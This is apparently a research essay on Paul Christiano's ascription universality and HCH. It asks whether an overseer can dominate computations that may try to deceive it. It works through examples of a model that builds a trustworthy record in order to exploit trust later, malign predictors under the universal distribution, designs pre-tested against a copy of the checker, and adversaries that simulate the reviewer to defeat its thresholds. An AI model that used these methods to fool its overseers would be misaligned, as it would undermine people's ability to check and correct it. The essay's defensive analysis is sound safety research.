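The author partly abandoned this reply because the universal distribution gives a low probability to being run on a computer. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but the universal distribution starts without that information, and updating on the fact that it is running on a machine could lead to strange conclusions. The author compares this to a person who finds it so unlikely that he should be a thinking being and not a rock that he concludes a thinking God must have made him. The old reply assumed that any hypothesis given substantial weight by the universal distribution deserves that weight, which depends on whether the distribution's starting assumptions are sound. The author still guesses that the universal distribution is probably not malign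 in practice.

### What the judge does not know

Christiano's conclusion concerns what the judge expects, so the argument also holds when the judge makes the same mistake as the reasoner. Shah's point that the definition allows A to accept convincing but invalid arguments affects the adviser's case in this way. Suppose the director trained in the same department as the engineer and also treats the average attack time as the minimum. When he hears that the adviser is counting on this habit, he thinks the adviser is confused, because an attack that takes centuries is no threat. He continues to trust the engineer's estimate over the adviser's and correctly concludes that, given what he believes, he should not expect a trick, but the backdoor still gets through.

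Ignorance can have the same effect as a shared mistake. Christiano thinks you should be fairly happy to learn that you would expect good results from an AI if you didn't know much chemistry. The commenter who questioned this thought that we shouldn't, by default, trust a less informed perspective over our own. Christiano agreed that when such a perspective expects no trick, either C can't trick A, or it can and the perspective is too weak to tell.

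Suppose a factory will run one of 50 chemical processes, chosen at random. One combines two substances that explode half the time, and the other 49 are harmless. Someone who knows no chemistry but has seen the safety record of such factories puts the risk at 1%, which is right on average. This estimate is reassuring in the sense that a chemist who sees which process the factory has chosen will put the risk at zero in 49 cases out of 50, and at 50% in the remaining case.

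The argument stops being reassuring if C knows chemistry and chooses the process. The definition lets the judge learn what C believes, but this may not alert her to the danger if she knows no chemistry, because she can't tell whether C is right that the substances explode. Unless she has seen other evidence that C's chemistry is reliable, she may regard this belief as an arbitrary opinion, like an adding program's views about God. A could then ignore everything C knows about explosives and the judge would still conclude that A dominates C.

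Christiano has a practical reason to keep considering such perspectives. Any proof that running a particular AI is a good idea will probably have to start from a limited set of facts, because nobody can put everything they know into it. He also expects to replace the definition before anyone relies on it. That is reasonable for an unfinished theory, but it doesn't answer the objection to the current definition.

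### Lucky tricks

Christiano grants that, even from a well-informed perspective, C will sometimes trick A. C may make an assumption that A considers silly but that happens to be true. Suppose the adviser dreams that a widely used cipher fails whenever the key contains his date of birth, and he builds the backdoor around this. The engineer gives the idea a one-in-a-billion chance, as she should. If it turns out to be true, the backdoor works. The director wouldn't have expected it to work either, so the engineer dominated the adviser throughout.

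She could have avoided this only by taking the dream seriously. But then she would also have to take seriously every other assumption with as little support. Almost any design is unsafe under some such assumption, so she could never approve anything.

Christiano admits that not expecting a trick to succeed is weaker than knowing it will fail. He thinks it should be good enough because people worry about AI safety on the basis of arguments that something bad will happen, and a technique that undermines those arguments removes the reason for worrying. Bad things may still happen, and he thinks people should keep looking for further reasons to expect them.

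This is a fair answer to the dream, but it is less reassuring because whether a trick counts as luck depends on what the judge can recognize as knowledge. To the judge who knows no chemistry, an attack based on real knowledge of explosives would also look like a lucky guess.

### Many attempts

Luck becomes more worrying when C gets many chances. If each of a million independent tricks has a one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

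1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

Suppose a million advisers each submit one design, and nobody knows which, if any, will succeed in tricking the engineer. She can dominate every adviser, but she and the director can both calculate that at least one will probably trick her. This doesn't contradict the derivation, which was about which actions are better. Suppose each design is worth 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of being a successful trick. If a successful trick causes a loss of 100,000, the expected loss per design is 0.1, and she should accept them all. If it causes a loss of ten million, the expected loss is 10, and she should reject them all. Dominance lets her make the right choice in both cases, but it doesn't guarantee that she is never tricked.

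The danger is greater if someone first tries all the designs on a copy of the engineer and submits only one that fooled the copy. The adviser behind that design may seem no better informed than the others when considered alone, since he may have had a one-in-a-million hunch like everyone else. But his design is now almost certain to fool the real engineer.

Christiano responds by applying the requirement to the entire process, including the selection. The winning adviser may not know that his design will work, but the process contains that information, because it tested the design on a copy of the engineer and the copy was fooled. If A dominates the whole process, A must take that result into account. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes A's task much larger, because A's resources have to keep pace with the computation it dominates. If an engineer with three times an adviser's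 resources could dominate him, then at the same ratio she would need about three million times his resources to dominate a process that ran a million advisers like him.

She would also need access to the process, for the same reason that inspecting the lookup table was not enough. Hubinger thinks the problem could arise in real AI systems through *distillation*, in which a powerful system trains a simpler one to do its job. The powerful system might plan something harmful and pass on only the resulting behavior, not the planning behind it.

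The boundaries of such a process aren't always obvious. Christiano points out that selection can occur inside a larger computation without anyone having set it up. For example, in a big enough group of people, some ideas spread at the expense of others, and we might ascribe beliefs to the ones that spread. He wants A to dominate these beliefs too. But HCH is an enormous group of people, so the same kind of selection could happen inside the reasoner. Shah notes that selection among ideas in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ humans should be much stronger than the natural selection that produced us.

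As a remedy, Christiano proposes having HCH inspect its own work. A filter finds the best argument that a computation is malicious and evaluates whether the argument is good. It runs this check three times and takes the majority verdict. Suppose a computation has probability ε of becoming malicious, and a checker with k times its budget has probability kε. Shah estimates that the probability of a malicious computation getting past the filter is about k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, this is one in ten billion.

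This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. But the checkers are copies of the same people, so if an idea has spread through the tree because people find it persuasive, the checkers are likely to find it persuasive too, in which case three checks are little better than one. Shah says that the harder case is the one where particular inputs make failure very likely, and that he doesn't understand Christiano's treatment of it.

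## When a good record is part of the deception

If the adviser wants the engineer to accept one bad design, he has good reason to submit many sound ones first. She checks each one, finds nothing wrong, and comes to trust him. Then he sends a design too complicated for her to check, and she relies on his record. The record is genuine, but an honest adviser would have the same one, so she can't use it to tell whether he is honest.

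The engineer can't solve this by ignoring records, because a record is often the only reason to trust a method that nobody can explain.

### Trusting a method because it works

Zhu doubted that HCH could reproduce the intuitions behind Ramanujan's results. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, guessed that HCH would have to work out how and why a theorem-prover that reasoned like Ramanujan succeeds, and then reason the same way. Christiano replied that HCH can often use an intuition simply "because it works", and has to find out more only when the intuition reflects further facts that past results can't confirm.

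Suppose the theorem-prover, P, sends Hardy statements about numbers without proofs. If Hardy is a Bayesian, someone who shifts belief toward the hypotheses that best predicted what happened, he can learn to trust P without understanding it. At first he thinks P is equally likely to be reliable or guessing, and a guess has an even chance of being true. He then tries to prove ten of the statements and succeeds with all ten. A reliable P would always send ten true statements, while a guesser would do so once in 1,024 attempts, so the odds are now 1,024 to 1 that P is reliable. HCH could reach the same conclusion by asking one of its copies whether P's past statements were true.

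But the intuitions behind those ten statements also suggest others that Hardy can neither prove nor refute. He might still be able to judge these other statements if he could see P's assumptions. *Towards formalizing universality* describes a program that deduces predictions from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow the program's deductions, see that the axioms would make the past data likely, and so come to believe the axioms. It can then deduce the same new conclusions as the program. But Hardy sees only P's statements, so he can learn from its successes only that its statements tend to be true.

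### Two hypotheses that the record can't separate

Hardy's record fits at least two hypotheses about P:

- H₁: P outputs true statements.
- H₂: P outputs true statements just in the cases I can check.

H₁ predicts that every statement Hardy checks will be true, and so does H₂. Each success therefore has probability 1 under both, and after n successes Bayes's rule gives

Pr(H₁ | n successes) / Pr(H₂ | n successes) = [Pr(H₁) / Pr(H₂)] × (1ⁿ / 1ⁿ) = Pr(H₁) / Pr(H₂)

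If Hardy initially thought H₁ was 20 times as likely as H₂, he should still think so after a thousand successes. Those successes rule out guessing but don't change the odds between H₁ and H₂.

The record even makes H₂ more probable. Suppose Hardy starts with a 50% chance that P is guessing and divides the rest between H₁ and H₂ at 20 to 1. After ten successes, the probability that P is guessing is almost zero, and H₁ and H₂ have gained what it lost in proportion to their earlier probabilities. H₁ rises from about 48% to 95%, and H₂ doubles from about 2.4% to 4.8%.

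Christiano answered that Hardy can still trust P on a new claim, even one he could never verify, as long as H₁ had the higher prior probability (its probability before any evidence). This is often reasonable, because under H₂ P's accuracy stops exactly where Hardy's ability to check stops, which would be a strange coincidence if P had no information about Hardy. It is much less strange if P has information about what Hardy can check and benefits from his trust.

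Other kinds of evidence can distinguish between the hypotheses. Suppose a new technique lets Hardy check ten claims that were out of reach when P made them, and all ten are true. If P's uncheckable claims were true only half the time under H₂, this result would multiply the odds by 1,024, to about 20,000 to 1. But this holds only if P hadn't predicted the technique, because otherwise P would have counted those ten claims among the ones Hardy could check.

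Hardy might also learn something about how P works. Christiano points out that if he wrote an automated mathematician that output only what a proof checker had passed, he would trust it mainly because of the checker and would have little need for a record. If one trusted process designs another, a reasoner that dominates the first will know the first's reasons for expecting the second to work. Reasons like these can favor H₁ directly, because they don't depend on which outputs anyone can check.

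AI developers face the same two hypotheses when they test a model. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes *inner alignment* as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that we can be confident about how they will behave in situations we can't check. A model that behaves well in the situations we can check may be doing so for the right reasons or the wrong ones.

### How much the remaining doubt matters

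Dai objected that Christiano's condition requires only that H₁ be more likely than H₂, so H₂ could have a probability of almost 50%. This seemed unsafe to him, especially in a scheme like iterated amplification that has to rely on such judgments many times, and he asked whether the probability of H₂ would have to be negligible instead.

Christiano asked where the 50% came from. It is the worst case that his condition allows, but Dai's concern about repeated use doesn't depend on it. At odds of 20 to 1, each process has a 20/21 chance of being the reliable kind. If HCH relies on fifty independent processes, the chance that at least one of them is of the second kind is

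1 − (20/21)^50 ≈ 0.91

To bring the chance that at least one of the fifty processes is of the second kind down to 1%, HCH would need odds of about 5,000 to 1 against it for each process, and it couldn't get those odds from any number of checked successes. If the same training method produced all fifty, they wouldn't be independent. That chance would then be lower, but if one process was of the second kind, many of the others probably would be too.

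Christiano's other reply was that H₂ is probably not catastrophic unless P is also optimizing "to push the system off the rails". Mathematics has an example of the harmless kind of failure. The logarithmic integral, a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number, gives too high an answer for every number that anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too low an answer for some larger numbers. A theorem-prover that output "the estimate is always too high" would be right in every case Hardy could compute and wrong for some larger numbers, so it would have misled him about prime numbers without exploiting him.

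A P is dangerous if it makes true statements to earn Hardy's trust so that it can exploit that trust later. It would save its false statement for when it would gain the most from his believing it. A harmless P makes mistakes wherever its method happens to fail, so most of them will matter little to him.

This is a good reply to the 91% figure, because that figure counts both kinds of P together. If only one in a hundred of the processes that fit H₂ is strategic, each process has a 1 in 2,100 chance of being strategic, and the chance that at least one of the fifty is strategic falls to about 2.4%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a strategic process could do. It also depends on the one-in-a-hundred figure, which I assumed and which the record can't confirm, because a strategic P and a harmless one have the same record too.

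Christiano therefore doesn't rely on the record to settle the matter. If P is strategic, something is happening inside it that its outputs don't reveal, and a reasoner has to know about this to dominate P. Dai asked whether the overseer then only needs to understand P well enough to make sure it isn't malign. Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know which facts P "knows", whether or not they relate to malice, but that this is still less than understanding everything P does. He gave the example of linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. He thinks it probably "knows" nothing that its user doesn't, even though the user would find it much harder to choose the line by hand.

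Hardy would thus have to discover that P has information about which of its claims he can't check and what it would gain if he believed them, but he might not have to understand how P arrives at its theorems.

### Explanations for success

A reasoner that can't look inside P might still ask which explanation of P's success is most plausible. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano imagines a program that forecasts whether the stock market will go up by filling in a large table of numbers according to an unfamiliar recipe. Learning that the program makes good forecasts is relatively easy, but finding out what the other entries in the table mean and whether to trust them is much harder.

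If a program is complicated, the bare claim that it makes good forecasts has a low prior probability, so a Bayesian has reason to look for an explanation of its success. Perhaps the recipe just happens to produce good forecasts. Or perhaps each entry describes a real pair of events, and the world has the kind of pattern that the recipe assumes. This would explain both why the forecasts come true and why the entries agree with facts we already know. Christiano hopes that the second explanation will be the more probable one exactly when we would accept it on reflection, though he calls the discussion speculative.

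But both facts would also have a single explanation if the program were strategic. Its forecasts would come true, and its table would agree with what we know, because it was trying to be trusted. Searching for the best explanation therefore protects the reasoner only if such explanations have a low enough prior probability, and some researchers think they may not.

### Models that predict well to gain influence

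*Open question*, an informal note on AI alignment, describes someone who searches for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past and uses it to predict the future. The search may turn up a "daemon", an agent with its own goals that predicts well because it has realized that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, the daemon may instead make whatever "predictions" help it achieve those goals at the user's expense. The author doesn't know whether this is a real problem, but is concerned that nobody has a strong argument against it.

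The prior determines how much weight such an agent gets. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) concerns the Solomonoff prior, or universal distribution, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If an honest description of our data took 1,000 bits, and a 990-bit program described a universe whose inhabitants had learned to predict the same data, the shorter program would start with 1,024 times the weight. Because both would predict the data equally well, the data would never reduce that lead.

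The inhabitants would have something to gain because people act on predictions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who ask a predictor what a human in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, so that they can get the answer early. The predictor receives the true answer only when the year is over, and by then people may already have acted on a false one.

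More data won't necessarily solve the problem, because the universal distribution's guarantee limits only its total error. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the data perfectly, that error can't exceed 1,000 bits, however long the data continue. But giving a probability of only 1 in 1,024 to what actually happens adds just ten bits of error, so the guarantee allows a hundred such mistakes and doesn't limit when they occur. A malicious program that made one would lose nearly all its weight relative to the honest program, but by then the false prediction might have achieved its purpose.

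### Detecting the models or improving the prior

Christiano considers this threat in *Universality and model-based RL*, which Shah summarizes in the Alignment Newsletter. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict the results of its actions and uses a planning algorithm to search for actions with good predicted results. Christiano's version uses HCH, or an approximation trained by iterated amplification, to learn a range of possible models of the world and, separately, a measure of how good each outcome is. A malicious model could influence the plan by making a harmful action look beneficial.

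The first remedy is for HCH to find and remove the malicious models. A malicious model knows its own goals, so if HCH dominates the model, HCH knows them too. This assumes that we can reasonably ascribe beliefs about those goals to the model, so it doesn't cover a model that will misbehave later but doesn't yet "know" that it will. The remedy also assumes that HCH can use what it knows to check each model for malice without being fooled by the model's contents.

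HCH also cannot discard every model that contains reasoning about deception. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the AI safety organization LawZero, distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. An honest predictor still has to represent other people's plans and lies, and even forecast the effects of its own answers. An honest model of the adviser would therefore include his plan to hide a backdoor. HCH has to keep that model while removing one that would conceal the backdoor to help him.

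The second remedy is for HCH to supply the prior. A malicious model gains influence when its prior over possible worlds is better than the one we gave the system. If HCH dominates the malicious models, its prior already includes whatever makes theirs good. In that case, Christiano expects the malicious models to predict less well than HCH as a whole, and so to have little effect.

This remedy doesn't require HCH to identify any particular model as malicious, but HCH does need all the useful information the malicious models contain about which worlds are likely. *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* suggests changing the prior more directly, with an "atheist prior" that would exclude the hypothesis that someone is simulating us. Potential simulators would then have no way to influence the predictions. Kosoy warns that this prior might be very difficult to build in practice.

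The second remedy works best if the malicious models predict worse than HCH. If a model gave each observed outcome 1% less probability than HCH did, its weight relative to HCH would fall by a factor of about 23,000 after a thousand observations. But a prior that is only as good as the model's doesn't guarantee that the model will predict worse. A malicious model could predict exactly as well as HCH until the occasion it was built to exploit, and it would then still have its initial relative weight, as H₂ did.

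Even so, a low starting weight limits the model's influence, because a model with weight w can't move the system's probability for any event by more than w. At odds of 20 to 1 against the model, the limit is about five percentage points. An error of that size may be acceptable in a forecast but still mislead a planner. Suppose a safe action is worth 10, and the malicious model predicts that a harmful one will be worth 1,000 while every honest model predicts it will be worth nothing. The harmful action's expected value is then 1,000/21, or about 48, and the planner will choose it. So a good prior protects the planner only if it makes the malicious model's weight so small that the weight times the largest payoff the model can predict is less than the value of the safe action.

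## Adversaries that compute the reasoner's own answer

A computation that can run the reasoner can find out what the reasoner will answer and then arrange the facts so that the answer is wrong. Unlike a theorem-prover that wins Hardy's trust with true statements, it doesn't have to wait for a moment when a false statement would be useful.

Suppose the engineer must state the probability p that the adviser's next design contains a backdoor, and the adviser has a program that reproduces her judgment exactly. He runs the program first to learn p, then adds a backdoor exactly when p is below one half. Any answer she gives will be wrong. If she says 0.3, the design has a backdoor and she should have said 1. If she says 0.5 or 0.7, it has none and she should have said 0.

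Even if she knows about the program and his rule, that doesn't help her. She can see that a low answer guarantees a backdoor, which is a reason to raise her answer, but once she raises it to one half she has a reason to lower it again. The director of her company is better placed because his opinion doesn't affect the design. When he hears that she said 0.3, he can be certain there is a backdoor.

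Now suppose the adviser reads the reasoner's probability p and adds a backdoor with probability 1 − p, using a random number that nobody can predict. The reasoner is right only if she says 0.5. If she says 0.3, for example, the chance of a backdoor is 0.7.

To see why the two rules differ, let f(p) be the chance of a backdoor when she answers p. Her answer is right when f(p) = p. Since f(p) is always between 0 and 1, its graph starts on or above the line y = p and ends on or below it. If f has no jumps, the graph must meet the line somewhere. The first rule jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, so its graph goes from above the line to below it without meeting it.

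A very steep rule still has a right answer, but she may struggle to give it exactly. Suppose the chance of a backdoor is 1 when p is at most 0.49, 0 when p is at least 0.51, and falls linearly in between. The right answer is 0.5, but if she says 0.501, the chance drops to 0.45.

Being right in this sense may not help her much either. When she says 0.5, her probability is exactly right, but half the designs still contain backdoors and she can't tell which.

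### Why dominance allows only continuous conditions

Jumps also create a problem for the dominance equation, 𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ], where 𝔼 is now the director's expectation and 𝔼¹ the engineer's. Let X be 1 if the design has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the adviser uses the threshold rule. The director thinks she is equally likely to answer 0.499 or 0.501.

Before he hears anything, the director gives a backdoor a probability of 0.5 and expects her answer to be 0.5 on average. The two values remain equal if he learns that her answer is between 0.49 and 0.51. But if he learns that it is below 0.5, he becomes certain of a backdoor while expecting her to say 0.499. The result would be just as bad if her possible answers were 0.4999999 and 0.5000001.

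This is why Christiano's definition restricts Φ to "open" conditions. He describes this kind of continuity as the minimum needed to avoid a paradox of self-reference, and he isn't sure he has found exactly the right property. Openness excludes the condition that her answer is exactly 0.5, because no finite number of digits can confirm it. But openness alone doesn't remove the paradox, because it still allows the condition that her answer is below one half, which the three digits of 0.499 are enough to confirm.

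A gradual condition works better. Instead of keeping some of her possible answers and discarding the rest, the director can give each one a weight w between 0 and 1 that changes continuously with the answer. The equation then becomes

𝔼[X · w] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] · w]

If w is 1 for answers below one half and 0 for the others, we have the sharp condition again, and the left side is 0.5 while the right side is about 0.25. If w instead falls steadily from 1 at an answer of 0.4 to 0 at an answer of 0.6, the left side is 0.2525 and the right side is about 0.25. The difference shrinks as her two possible answers move closer together, so she can satisfy the equation as closely as she likes.

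### No computable method finds every pattern

Hilary Putnam used this kind of adversary in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly evidence supports a claim. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, Putnam argued that no such definition can achieve what a reasonably good human judge might without one. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2017), explains that Putnam saw the definition as a design for a learning machine and set out to prove that a "cleverest possible" machine cannot exist.

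The machine sees a sequence of zeros and ones and gives a probability that the next digit will be 1. In the simplest version of the argument, it has to meet two conditions:

1. On any sequence that a computer program can generate, the machine's probability for the correct next digit eventually rises above one half and stays there.
2. A computer can calculate the machine's probabilities.

No machine meets both conditions. If a machine meets the second, we can write a program that runs the machine before each digit, outputs 1 if the machine's probability of a 1 is below one half, and outputs 0 otherwise. A computer program generates this sequence, so the first condition applies to it. But the machine never gives the correct digit a probability above one half.

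Laplace's rule shows how this works. After seeing n digits, of which k were ones, the rule gives the next digit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. Before the first digit this is 1/2, so the program outputs 0. The rule then gives 1/3, and the program outputs 1. The next two probabilities are 2/4 and 2/5, so the program outputs 0 and then 1, and it alternates forever. The rule misses this simple pattern because it only counts ones and ignores their order. We could add a test for alternation, but the improved rule would also be a program, so an adversary could run it to produce a different sequence that defeats it.

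Putnam thought that scientists could escape the argument because they use whatever theories people propose. They can rely on the earliest proposed theory that fits all the data so far, and they will eventually settle on the true theory if anyone proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that this describes a general approach, not a specific method. Once we specify where the theories come from, the resulting method faces the same difficulty as Carnap's. Still, Putnam's condition that somebody proposes the right theory resembles Christiano's practical version of universality, in which the reasoner receives C as a hint.

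Another way out is to use probabilities that can't be computed, such as those given by the universal distribution, which meets the first condition. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that if people can use only computable methods, they can't use a mixture of all those methods. Neither the adviser nor the company could run such a reasoner.

A weaker standard requires only a program that approaches the probabilities from below, without ever showing how close it has come. The universal distribution meets that standard, but Sterkenburg argues that this isn't enough for it to serve as a learning machine. Predicting the next digit requires dividing one such probability by another, and we can't generally approach the ratio from below.

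The problem gets harder when the reasoner needs opinions about mathematics as well as sequences. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study probabilities for statements in a language that includes arithmetic. They show that several natural requirements, such as giving every arithmetical truth a probability of 1, lead to probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define, and so no computer can calculate. When the requirements are weakened in the most natural way, the probabilities become definable but are still not computable.

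### How complex a predictor has to be

A reasoner with ascription universality only has to dominate computations somewhat smaller than itself, so Putnam's result doesn't settle whether a reasoner could dominate every adversary up to a given size.

Legg (2006) answers a version of this question in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He measures a sequence's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and a predictor's complexity by the length of the shortest program that implements it. A predictor *learns* a sequence if, after some point, it always predicts the next digit correctly. There is no limit on the time or data it may use.

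Some simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. If a million random digits come first and only zeros follow, a predictor that always says 0 will be right from the million-and-first digit onward. But no simple predictor can learn *every* sequence up to a high level of complexity. The proof uses Putnam's adversary:

1. Take any predictor and write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor gets every digit wrong.
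2. This program contains the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its output. So the complexity of the sequence is at most that of the predictor plus a constant c.
3. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence from step 1 must be more complex than n.
4. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be greater than n − c.

Legg also shows that a predictor needn't be much more complex than this. Consider all programs of up to n bits, and let h be the number of them that produce digits forever. The predictor has h built in. To predict the next digit, it runs all the programs side by side until h of them have produced enough digits, finds one that matches the data so far, and copies its next digit. Eventually the data rule out every wrong sequence. If n is 1,000, this predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

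This is encouraging for Christiano's hope that A can dominate C while being only slightly more powerful. But there is no general procedure for finding h, because that would mean working out which programs run forever, so we may have no way to build the predictor even though it exists. Legg also finds that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what we can prove about prediction algorithms. So even if the company had a reasoner powerful enough to deal with every adviser up to a certain size, the director might be unable to prove it.

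Legg notes that the argument for the lower bound works whether complexity is measured by program length, running time, or any other measure that increases only slightly when a program also has to reverse one digit. But the adversary has to run the whole predictor before it has a digit to reverse, so it needs at least as much time as the predictor does.

### Forecasts that hold up against an adversary

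Predicting each digit may be too strict a requirement. A weather forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain on a particular day can still be *calibrated*, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days when she says 70%, and likewise for her other forecasts. The panel that gave every bridge a 0.9 chance of holding was calibrated in the same way.

In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid pointed out that no forecasting system is calibrated on every sequence. The threshold rule shows this. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half, it will rain every day the forecaster says 30% and never on a day she says 70%.

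Legg explains that a predictor that randomizes its guesses still does no better than a coin toss, because the adversary can estimate the predictor's probabilities and output whichever digit the predictor is less likely to guess. However, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence, provided the adversary must act before seeing her random choice.

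Suppose the engineer has answered 0.49 a hundred times, and 53 of those designs had backdoors, four more than her answer implied. She has also answered 0.51 a hundred times, and 49 of those designs had backdoors, two fewer than implied. Under one method, she answers 0.49 for the next design with probability 1/3 and 0.51 with probability 2/3.

If the design has a backdoor, an answer of 0.49 adds to the surplus, while an answer of 0.51 reduces the shortfall. If it has none, the effects are reversed. When we weight each effect by the size of the error it changes, these odds make the effects of the two answers nearly cancel out on average, whatever the adviser does. Even if he knows her odds and her whole record, he has almost no way to make her calibration worse.

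She can always find a suitable pair of neighboring answers, because an answer of 0 can never have a shortfall and an answer of 1 can never have a surplus. Unless some answer has a perfect record, the record must change from surplus to shortfall somewhere between them. The neighboring answers can be very close together, so she needs very little randomness. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Sham Kakade and Foster with noticing this about some calibration results.

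However, the random choice has to stay hidden from the adviser. If the engineer is a program that takes its random numbers from a seed the adviser can read, he can run the program with the same seed and apply the threshold rule as before.

A second approach doesn't require secrecy. *Defensive forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) develops it from a betting game. A sceptic announces how many tickets he would buy or sell at every possible price p, where each ticket pays 1 if the event happens. The number cannot jump as the price changes. The forecaster looks at his plan and then picks p, which is both her forecast and the ticket price.

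The reasoner can always pick a price at which the sceptic can't gain. If he would buy at every price, she picks 1, and he pays at least as much for each ticket as it can return. If he would sell at every price, she picks 0, and he gives the tickets away. If he would buy at some prices and sell at others, the amount he buys must pass through zero at some price in between, and she picks that price, so he doesn't trade. The outcome then makes no difference to him, even if an adversary chooses it after seeing the price.

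This also makes her forecasts good, because we can design a sceptic who would get rich if they went wrong in a particular way. For example, if it rained on most of the days when she said about 30%, a sceptic who bought tickets at around that price would profit. Since he can't, her forecasts can't have this fault for long. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) applies the same strategy to several other problems, such as combining expert advice.

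Calibration alone is a low standard. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., since half of the digits are ones, but she doesn't distinguish even-numbered digits from odd ones. *Predictions as statements and decisions* calls this a lack of *resolution*. It also gives a defensive strategy that guarantees both calibration and resolution, as measured by any continuous test.

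These guarantees are compatible with the threshold rule because they cover only continuous tests. Against that rule, a defensive forecaster tends to give answers very close to one half, some slightly below it and some slightly above. A trader who bought a ticket whenever the forecaster went below one half, and sold one otherwise, would win every time. But his plan switches abruptly from buying to selling at one half, so the guarantee doesn't apply to him. If his plan changed gradually, he would buy and sell almost nothing at the prices the forecaster chose.

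Decisions often jump at a threshold as well. Suppose approving a sound design gains 1, approving one with a backdoor loses 1, and rejecting a design gains nothing. The engineer should approve a design whenever she puts the probability of a backdoor below 0.5, but the adviser adds a backdoor to exactly those designs. If she answers 0.499 and 0.501 equally often, she will approve half of his designs, all of which will have backdoors. The company loses 0.5 per design submitted on average, although her forecasts implied that approving these designs would roughly break even.

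She could avoid this by approving designs with a probability that falls gradually as p rises. She would then approve about half of the designs with p near 0.5, whether or not they have backdoors, and her average loss would be close to zero. But this again requires a random choice that the adviser can't predict.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar idea to every statement in a mathematical language at once. Its algorithm, a *logical inductor*, gives each statement a probability and revises it each day. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise.

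The traders are programs that buy and sell these shares. Each must run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. The prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

To set the prices, the algorithm simulates the traders, limits each one's losses, and combines them into a single trader. It then works out how this trader would respond to any set of prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument about crossing a line to many quantities at once, and it guarantees that at some set of prices the trader gains nothing, whichever statements are true. The algorithm searches until it is close enough to such prices that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gains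 are less than a dollar.

Garrabrant and colleagues test this on a version of the threshold rule, using a statement that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly lower, traders would buy, and if it were clearly higher, they would sell. Over time, the inductor prices such statements ever closer to 80 cents, until no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents the price will fall on.

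The limit on traders' computing time matters as much as continuity does. A trader that could compute the day's price in advance could buy one share when the price was going to be below 80 cents and sell one when it wasn't. Its order wouldn't depend on the price announced that day, so it would count as continuous, and it would win every time. The inductor can satisfy its criterion only because no polynomial-time trader can compute its prices.

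A logical inductor also comes to trust its own future beliefs. Let 𝔼ₙ be its expectations on day n and 𝔼ₗ its expectations on some later day. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the later prices. Then for any efficiently described sequence of quantities X with values between 0 and 1,

𝔼ₙ[X · w] ≈ 𝔼ₙ[𝔼ₗ[X] · w]

where the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. This has the same form as the gradual version of the dominance equation. Today's inductor is the judge, and its later self is the reasoner. Roughly speaking, if we ask the inductor how likely a statement is, given that it will later think the statement more than 95% likely, its answer will be at least 95%, even if it doubts the statement now.

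The weights must be continuous for the same reason as before. Suppose a statement is true exactly when the inductor will later give it a probability below 0.5. Today's inductor assigns the statement a probability close to zero on the condition that its later probability will be exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 on the condition that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this desirable, because the inductor can rely on its later probabilities in general and still predict that they will fail on a paradox.

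This comes close to dominance, but there are important differences. The inductor's later self has all the information its earlier self had, so it automatically meets Christiano's requirement that the reasoner know whatever the judge knows. When a company's director judges an engineer, nothing guarantees that the engineer knows everything the director does.

The other difference is that these properties hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how soon the properties take effect are poor. The criterion also allows each trader a limited profit. A trader who makes a thousand dollars early on and nothing afterward doesn't violate it, and the adviser may need to succeed only once.

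### What it costs to run the reasoner

Every adversary that defeats a forecaster in this way needs her answer before it acts. If it gets that answer by running her in full, it must do at least as much computation as she does. Since the forecaster A has k times the computation budget of the adversary C, with k greater than 1, C runs out before it can finish running A.

Suppose k is 3 and the adviser has 1,000 hours of computing time. His reviewer then has 3,000 hours, so he can't finish simulating her. The threshold rule therefore doesn't show that ascription universality is impossible, because an adversary that runs A in full is outside the class that A has to dominate.

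This protection lasts only as long as the reasoner has more computing time than the adversary. If the company assigns a 900-hour reviewer to the same adviser, the adviser can simulate her entire review and still have 100 hours left.

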